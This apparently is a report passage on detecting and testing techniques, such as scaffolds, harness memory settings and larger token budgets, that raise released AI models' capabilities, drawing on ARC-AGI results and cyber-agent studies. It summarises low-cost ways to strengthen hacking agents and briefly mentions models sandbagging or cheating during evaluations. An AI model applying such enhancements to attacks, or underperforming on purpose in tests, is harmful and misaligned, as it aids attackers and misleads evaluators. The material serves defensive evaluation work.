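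Goemans and colleagues say only that developers "could" monitor these channels or "may consider" it. They name no developer that does so, although most of them work at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that the practice is not yet standard, since a company might monitor these channels without announcing it.

Part of the reason may be how companies think about risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover less systematically the tools it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. A company with such a framework has no obvious place to record that an outsider's scaffold has made its model much better at something.

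Governments have no settled method either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the work still to be done on six technical capacities that AI governance needs. One is "ecosystem monitoring", which means understanding how AI development and use are evolving so that decision-makers can anticipate problems.

Other organisations already do some of this monitoring for their own reasons. ARC Prize, for example, checks claims about new scaffolds to keep its leaderboard accurate, and all the winning solutions in its contest are open source. A monitor could build on these checks and solutions without repeating the work.

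### What each source shows, and when

A paper usually gives the most complete account of a technique, with a description of the method and a comparison against a baseline. But it appears only after the authors have finished their experiments, and they will often have chosen tasks that suit the technique. Code shows exactly what the technique does and lets a tester run it the same day, but a repository may include no measurements. Posts on social media can appear before either, but they often contain only a claim and a chart.

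The order in which a technique's paper, code and leaderboard results appear varies. In late 2025 a start-up called Poetiq announced high scores on ARC-AGI and released its code, and ARC Prize then verified one of the results. A monitor who read only papers would have missed all of this.

Contests also affect when methods become public. The 2025 ARC Prize contest ran from 26 March to 3 November, so a team that found a good method in April had a reason to keep it from rivals for half a year. In 2026 the organisers added mid-contest prizes for the best open-source solutions. ARC Prize (2026) describes the first of these, worth $37,500, as an incentive to try new ideas and push them further. The prize also lets monitors see methods months earlier.

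Leaderboards show a result before anyone has to understand the method, and they are much easier to check automatically than thousands of papers.

### Poetiq and ARC-AGI-2

The most useful signal on a leaderboard is a jump in score without a change to the model's parameters, because the improvement must then come from the scaffold, prompts, tools, inference compute or test conditions.

Poetiq, for example, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% with a program that has the model propose a solution, criticise it, revise it and check it before answering. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* reports that Poetiq had six people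 and did no retraining.

ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop. It suits ARC puzzles well because a proposed rule can be checked against the example pairs, and any rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. ARC Prize created a leaderboard category for such systems, called "Model Refinements", which makes it much easier for a monitor to distinguish gains due to scaffolds from those due to new models.

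Poetiq first claimed to have beaten the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2, as The Decoder, an AI news site, reported, but the claim covered only the public puzzles, and the verified result was lower. Anyone can tune a system to public puzzles, and models may have been trained on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, therefore gives top scores only on puzzles that the organisers keep at least partly private. A monitor still shouldn't ignore an unverified claim, because waiting for verification reduces the warning time. When the code is public, as Poetiq's was, testers can run it themselves.

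Poetiq's system spent about 38 times as much per puzzle as the plain model, so some of the improvement may have come from extra compute rather than the design of the loop. A fairer baseline would give the plain model the same $31 per puzzle, for example by letting it try each puzzle 38 times and submitting its most common answer. Spending that much was not extraordinary for the time, though. Tom's Guide put Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for longer reasoning, at about $77 per puzzle.

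Using more tokens can change a model's ranking even without a new scaffold. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A monitor therefore needs to record token use along with every score.

The loop worked with several companies' models, which suggests that it contributed something itself and is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model. Poetiq reported a similar improvement on Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes strong results with models from OpenAI and xAI. One of these, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, passed 40% on the easier ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per puzzle, according to The Decoder.

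The technique may not work outside ARC. ARC Prize found that the refinement scaffolds of 2025 were specific to one domain, and that models had probably trained on ARC-like data. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour names while solving a puzzle, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Some of the score may therefore reflect familiarity with the format.

A monitor in December 2025 would have had good reason to pass the refinement loop to testers anyway. It was public, needed no training, and could be used on any task where results can be reliably checked, such as writing a working exploit. ARC Prize also expected companies to build such improvements into their own products. By June 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The newer model was stronger in many ways, so its score doesn't show that refinement loops caused the rise.

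### The two scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it acts compared with people. Faisal reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, with no change to the model itself.

The setups differ in what they retain between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

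OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as many output tokens.

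ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It has since decided to publish results with and without those settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter result matters more for identifying dangerous capabilities, because an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker setup, but the standard score is still a useful baseline.

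Outside developers have reported an even larger gap. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says it got 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The 99.95% figure is self-reported, and the two scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
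| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Strands Agents' figure) | 30.16% | 99.95% | 69.8 |

Someone reading the leaderboard could mistake these gaps for the discovery of a powerful new technique, when OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The leaderboard shows when somebody measured the gain, which may be long after people began to benefit from it. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol for dangerous capabilities in a harness that discarded its reasoning could have underestimated the capabilities ordinary users already had.

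This case is more striking than Poetiq's because the adapter improved the score at a lower cost. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, and its best run with the adapter cost $18,817. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its score with the standard harness at maximum effort. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times faster, so extra inference compute can't explain the improvement.

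The gap is narrower for GPT-6.2 Astra because the adapted score had almost no room to rise after GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, while the standard score rose by nearly 8 points. The narrower gap therefore doesn't mean that memory matters less to the newer model. Once systems have nearly solved a benchmark, it can no longer reveal a better scaffold, so a monitor has to keep moving to harder benchmarks. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal.

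### Reading a leaderboard without being misled

Comparing scores from different setups can overstate the improvement between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed two setups. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

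ARC Prize's *Results* table gives one figure per model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6 appears at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. An automated monitor could easily copy these figures, record a gain of 92 percentage points, and wrongly credit all of it to the new model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses, and a monitor should collect that information with the score.

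Even an accurate score may not show which technique produced it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, without internet access and with limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write and test programs to solve each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent records the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out in files for later use. The system also uses a compressed version of the model, faster text generation and, in one submission for each test, weights trained with reinforcement learning.

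Frieder attributes the result to the combination of components rather than to any single one. That is plausible, but it leaves monitors with a difficult choice between studying the whole system, which might not transfer to other tasks, and removing one component at a time to see which ones matter. Comparing the system's score with the plain model's under the same limits would at least show how much the components add in total.

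Some gains may come from techniques that are never described publicly. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. The model built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, search for moves and predict how guards will patrol. A record of the harness would show only that the model could run code, so a monitor would have to read the logs to find out what made the difference.

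This suggests recording each entry's exact model version, reasoning setting, harness, cost and set of tasks, and whether anyone independent has checked the result. An alert could then go out when a fixed model's score improves by more than it normally varies between runs. Another could flag a large fall in cost at the same score, since one scaffold can use many times more tokens than another with a similar success rate. ARC-AGI is far from any harmful field, so the same rules would be more informative on Cybench, whose cybersecurity challenges are closer to what an attacker would do.

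### Screening papers automatically

Leaderboards cover only techniques that somebody has submitted, so the monitor has to screen text to find the rest. A good filter selects work that makes an existing model better at something, whether or not the result is impressive. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The score is remarkable for so small a model, but the filter should reject this work because it doesn't improve an existing model.

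Programs for spotting new technology in publications are older than language models. In the early 2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) program to detect emerging technical capabilities automatically from scientific papers and patents. As part of this program, Kathleen McKeown and colleagues built a system to predict which new scientific terms would become influential. They tested it on 3.8 million full articles and 48 million bibliographic records. The full text was significantly more useful than the records alone, and using both gave the most accurate predictions.

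This result supports reading whole papers instead of titles and citation counts. But a new scientific concept may take years to become influential, while a prompting technique can spread in weeks. Waiting until a term has begun to appear in many papers would also mean identifying the technique late.

Another approach is to have a language model judge a method from its description. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a system pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. The system was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on about 6,000 pairs and able to look up related papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

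The researchers also recruited 25 human experts to judge ideas about language processing. The experts were right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers. Today's models are much stronger and may now beat chance without fine-tuning.

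The experts' score is a reason for concern about relying on a few specialists to skim abstracts, but it doesn't follow that the system could find dangerous enhancements. Wen and colleagues tested predictions of which of two ideas would work better, made without seeing any results. A monitor reading a finished paper knows that the technique worked in the paper's experiments and has to judge whether it will work on other models and on harmful tasks. The system would be most useful for ideas that appear in a post or repository without measurements.

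### Why a good screen still produces many false alarms

Important techniques are also rare, whereas every pair in that study contained a better idea. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor collects 10,000 papers and 5 of them describe important techniques. A screen that catches 90% of the important papers will find 4 or 5. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,995, or about 500 papers, only 0.9% of the flagged papers will be important.

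The general formula is

share of flags that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)),

where p is the share of papers that matter, s is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The table gives results for several screens, each applied to the same 10,000 papers.

| Important papers caught | Other papers wrongly flagged | Expected real finds | False alarms | Papers to read per real find |
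|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | about 500 | about 112 |
| 100% | 5% | 5 | about 500 | about 101 |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | about 100 | about 23 |
| 77% | 23% | 3.9 | about 2,300 | about 600 |

Raising the catch rate to 100% hardly reduces the amount of reading, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% reduces it by almost four-fifths. The last row assumes a screen that is right 77% of the time on both important and unimportant papers. That figure comes from Wen and colleagues, who measured something else, so the row only illustrates the effect of important papers being rare.

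Screening saves most of the reading time, even with only one real find per 112 flagged papers. At half an hour each, the flagged papers would take about 250 hours to read, compared with 5,000 hours for the full set of 10,000. A second screen that also caught 90% of the important papers and wrongly passed 5% of the others would leave about 29 papers, of which 4 would matter. One specialist could read those 29 in two days.

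With two screens, an important paper is more likely to be missed. Each one now has an 81% chance of passing both, and the chance that all five pass is only about 35%. The calculation assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. Two prompts to the same language model probably won't, because whatever made the model overlook a paper the first time may do so again. A human reader, a different model or a leaderboard alert would be a better second check.

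Nobody knows how many papers in 10,000 matter. If 50 did instead of 5, the first screen in the table would produce a real find for every 12 papers flagged, and the monitor's job would be far easier. The catch rate is uncertain too, because a monitor rarely learns about the papers it missed. It can estimate the rate by mixing papers on techniques that turned out to matter into a batch of ordinary ones. The papers on important techniques have to be newer than the screening model's training data, or the model may already have learned which ones became famous. Wen and colleagues took this precaution with their 1,585 test pairs.

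### Choosing what to test

Testers may have time for only a few of the techniques that pass screening. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain can help compare the size of improvements, but it doesn't show who could use them or for what. Five other criteria help assess danger: how widely the technique applies, what it costs, how much skill it takes, whether it works on open-weight models, and how close it is to a harmful field. Poetiq's loop, judged on what was known in December 2025, shows how to apply these criteria.

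| Criterion | Evidence on Poetiq's loop | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Worked with several companies' models, but the scaffold was made for one kind of puzzle | Medium |
| Cost | No training; about $31 per puzzle with Gemini 3 Pro | Medium to high |
| Skill needed | Six people built it; others could download the code | High |
| Open-weight models | Good results with GPT-OSS-120B on an easier test | High |
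| Closeness to a harmful field | Puzzles with coloured grids | Low |

The ratings are judgements, and some rest on stronger evidence than others. It is easier to show that a technique works across models than across tasks, and generality across tasks matters more here. A scaffold might work with every model on the market but solve only grid puzzles. ARC Prize noted that developers could use existing tools, such as GEPA and DSPy, to build more general refinement systems, provided that something could check the answers. The monitor can therefore ask, for each dangerous task, whether anything can check the answers.

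The monitor has to judge cost from the attacker's position. A price of $31 per answer would hardly matter to someone who needed one working exploit, but it would add up for someone attacking thousands of targets. The monitor also has to judge the skill needed to use the method, which can be far lower than the skill needed to invent it. Frieder's system required considerable engineering to fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto four modest graphics processors. If Frieder's code and compressed model were public, others could skip most of that work.

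Techniques that work on open-weight models deserve extra attention because nobody can withdraw those models once they are released. Frieder's result also shows why a monitor shouldn't assume that only the largest commercial systems benefit from elaborate scaffolds.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for greater concern. A general prompting trick might get 3 for everything except closeness to a harmful field, where it gets 0, for a total of 12. A scaffold that plans laboratory work with dangerous pathogens might get 3 for closeness, 2 for cost, 2 for open-weight models, 1 for skill and 0 for generality, for a total of 8. The prompting trick would rank higher, even though the laboratory scaffold may be more urgent to test.

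A better shortlist would reserve some places for cheap techniques that work across many tasks and others for narrow techniques that could easily be turned to serious harm. Poetiq's loop works on ARC puzzles, which are harmless, but it could qualify for the second group because an exploit also has a clear test of success.

For each technique on the list, testers need the code or a description detailed enough to rebuild it, the original baseline and budget, and the dangerous task on which the monitor expects it to help. The monitor should also record rejected techniques and the reason for each rejection, so that testers know which to revisit when a stronger model appears.

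## Testing new techniques on models already released

The techniques on a monitor's shortlist look dangerous on paper, and testers have to find out which really are. They run a dangerous capability evaluation on a released model, then run it again with the new technique added. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the scores measures how much the technique improves that model's performance on those tasks.

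### Making a fair comparison

A controlled test has five steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and the set of tasks.
2. Measure a baseline with the best public scaffold for that kind of task, running each task several times.
3. Add the technique, with the same tools and the same budget of tokens, time and attempts.
4. Raise the budget for both versions until the scores level off.
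5. Read the records of failed runs to see whether the model failed or the software around it did.

An unequal budget can make a technique look much better than it is. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that no language model did very well at exploiting software flaws. Meta gave each model a program's source code and asked for an answer with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, built a scaffold called Naptime, which lets a model reason and gives it a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check on its answers. They reported scores up to 20 times higher. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on a group of tests that require exploiting a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

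That comparison is between a single attempt with Meta's prompt and at least ten with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt, so equal numbers of attempts can be compared.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
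| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

When Naptime and Meta's prompt each get 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's gain from Naptime shrinks from 20-fold to fivefold. The budgets are still unequal, because one attempt with Naptime can take up to 16 steps. But retrying alone would probably not have closed the gap, because Meta's prompt had produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected its scores to level off at around 0.50 however many times a model tried.

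GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, partly because smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. The wording of the prompt also held smaller models back. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A tester who had stopped at 0.26 would have badly underestimated how much the technique helps a small model.

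Flaws in the tasks can instead inflate scores. In another group of tests, some problems had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Token use can also be hard to interpret. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that, among several scaffolds for OpenAI's Codex, those with higher average scores on ARC-AGI-3 also used more tokens. The extra tokens may have caused the improvement, but an agent that reaches more levels of a game also keeps using tokens after a weaker agent has stopped. Testers can avoid this problem by plotting each version's score against the number of tokens used, instead of comparing only the totals.

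A technique from a maths paper will usually need adjustment before it works on a hacking task. If testers adjust it on the same tasks they use for scoring, they will overstate the gain. In its guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities, METR (2024) therefore recommends improving the agent on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

The guidelines also distinguish failures by how easily someone could fix them. A refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget left is a "spurious" failure. Testers should correct these even during the final test, because an attacker would. Wrong reasoning about a difficult concept is a "real" failure. Testers should try to fix these on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer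 mistakes but run out of tokens. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

Testers have to give the baseline the same fixes as the new technique, or they will attribute gains from their own debugging to the technique. Some failures come from the scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, each scaffold had its own typical way of failing, which recurred with both models in the experiment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among large AI developers, testers also vary the prompts, check that the training data didn't include the test answers, and consider whether a model with a low score was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

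### What $36 of computing can add

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has an open-weight model and a little computing power, but no help from experts or stronger models. They measured how much the attacker could improve a hacking agent using five methods.

| Method | What changes | When the attacker spends the compute |
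|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The agent starts the task again from the beginning | During the attack |
| More rounds of interaction | Each attempt can take more steps | During the attack |
| Iterative prompt refinement | After each failure, the model writes advice for the next attempt | During the attack |
| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs | Beforehand, on practice tasks |
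| Iterative workflow refinement | The model rewrites its own scaffold, and the attacker keeps the best version | Beforehand, on practice tasks |

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing scaffold from New York University, on tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a competition for high school students. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness or breaking a code. They discarded 10 unsolvable tasks from the original 100, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each set.

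The unimproved agent, allowed up to 20 rounds of interaction, scored an average of 0.58 on its first attempt. Wei and colleagues then gave each method 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about two hours on the four-chip machine they used and costs less than $36. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, equivalent to solving at least 29 of the 36 tasks instead of about 21.

When the agent can retry, the score is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, Wei and colleagues estimate this chance as

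pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a 25% chance with one attempt and a 62% chance with three.

Prompt refinement produced the largest gain. The budget allowed at most 15 refined attempts, compared with 33 plain ones, but the refined ones achieved more because the model used information from its earlier failures. The method is a good example of a low-compute enhancement that a test based on plain retries would miss, since it needs only one extra call to the model after each failure.

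For self-training, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once through the practice tasks and collected 33 successful runs. After five training passes through these runs, the fine-tuned model outperformed the original on the 36 unseen tasks, whatever the number of attempts. After ten passes, its attempts had become too similar, so it gained less from retrying. The process took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, which left enough for only about three attempts at each task. Workflow refinement also found scaffolds that beat the original, but the results varied a lot between rounds, and each round took about two GPU-hours.

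The 40% figure comes from comparing one attempt with many, so it includes the benefit of trying again. This is the right comparison for estimating what an attacker with $36 could do. Plain retrying with the same budget is a better baseline for judging prompt refinement as a new technique, and the gain over that baseline was smaller.

The experiment is also small, with only 36 tasks, all for high school students. The error estimates account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. Extra attempts and rounds also improved results on two harder benchmarks, NYU CTF and Cybench, so the evidence that they help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help. Wei and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, web browsing and human inspection of failures, all of which a capable attacker could add.

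### Why cyber tasks are easy to improve on

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is especially open to this kind of improvement. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, because the code is broken or the database has returned private records. An agent can use this strong verifier to decide when to stop retrying and to select successful runs for self-training. Attackers also have a financial reason to keep spending on compute, and they can often afford it. Victims of ransomware alone pay criminals more than a billion dollars a year, by the estimate Wei and colleagues cite.

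Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later measured the value of a verifier directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). Models could submit unlimited answers, and in half of the runs the researchers told them after each one whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on maths problems and command-line tasks, perhaps because models can already check much of that work by running code.

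Real attacks are less clearly defined than CTF challenges. Glazunov and Brand point out that a challenge always contains a flaw and makes clear where to send the input, while security researchers spend much of their time finding the right place to look. A strong verifier can confirm that an attack worked, but it doesn't help with that search.

An attacker also can't always try again. Wei and colleagues call a setting non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or make identical copies of it, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. In a stateful setting, earlier actions have lasting effects. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the agent can't undo that.

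In a setting that can't be reset, the attacker has one attempt and can't use repeated sampling or prompt refinement. More rounds within that attempt still helped the agent, but only up to 40 rounds, which used 2.53 GPU-hours. The attacker can also still use self-training and workflow refinement by doing them beforehand on a copy of the target. Testers therefore need to report separate scores for a single attempt and for many attempts. A technique that greatly improves only the many-attempt score is a bigger threat to software that attackers can download than to a live network.

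By the same reasoning, biological work should be harder to improve by trial and error, since an experiment can take days and use up materials.

### How large the budget should be

Wei and colleagues advise testers to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and to show that it has. This used to take little compute. In METR's (2024) tests of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, although the tasks were fairly easy.

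That changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, but a reliable test needs many tasks and several runs of each.

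AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which here means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, without any new technique, increased the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

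AISI also found that, in simulated attacks on whole networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no technical skill from the user.

McFadyen and colleagues examined the pattern across seven benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold for all five that weren't about cybersecurity. To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they looked at the last doubling of the budget:

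g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

The value g is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They treated a curve as level if g was below 1. If a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million, g is about 0.7 and the curve is level. If it instead scores 61% at 10 million, g is about 3.3 and the curve is still rising.

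| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Still rising at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
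| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the budget rose by only about a third and every model was still improving. On AISI's own set of 71 cyber challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

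McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Crediting any correct submission is appropriate for an attacker who can check every answer, but it overstates the gain for someone who has to choose one piece of medical or biological advice and can't tell which is best.

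Testers can estimate in advance how many tokens a task needs. AISI found that the number rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may be the most dangerous. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

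Fixed token limits are still useful for comparing models, though the resulting scores don't show how dangerous those models could be. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some measurements because, without it, the best models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated.

The budget should also be one that an attacker would find worth spending. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. As the budget grows, this figure usually falls at first, then rises once the extra spending only prolongs runs that will fail. A technique that halves the cost per success can therefore be important even if it doesn't change the highest score.

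### When a new scaffold adds little

In some tests, the technique brings almost no gain, and often the model already has the skill that the technique was meant to supply. METR's 2024 experiment used 195 tasks, including programming, answering questions and fixing servers. In METR's simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of tasks before any post-training. By June 2023, OpenAI's post-training had raised this to 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These improvements raised the score to only 38%.

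METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent. However, each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish no gain from a fairly large one. METR also lacked full access to the model, and the tasks weren't specifically dangerous. AutoGPT and another open-source scaffold did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a disappointing result may only reflect a badly built scaffold.

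The pattern held for much newer models. In February 2026, METR repeated its earlier comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, using newer versions of both products. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results on many random samples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%. METR then quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

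Before accepting these results, METR read the records of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. It also searched for cheating. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, which suggested another reason for the small difference. People mostly use these products interactively, so features that help a programmer may add nothing when the agent works alone.

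Built-in reasoning may also replace part of what a scaffold does. Starace compared three scaffolds with reasoning switched off for every model to control costs. The gap of up to 28 points he found between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 may therefore partly reflect planning that the model would have done itself with reasoning on, so testers should usually leave it on.

When a technique produces no gain in a test, that result applies only to the model, tasks and budget tested. For example, extra tokens helped 2024 agents little but helped 2026 agents a great deal.

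### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI first fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

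OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability, a threshold in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. The gain came partly from the model no longer refusing, which exposed knowledge it already had, and partly from new skill, especially in using a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

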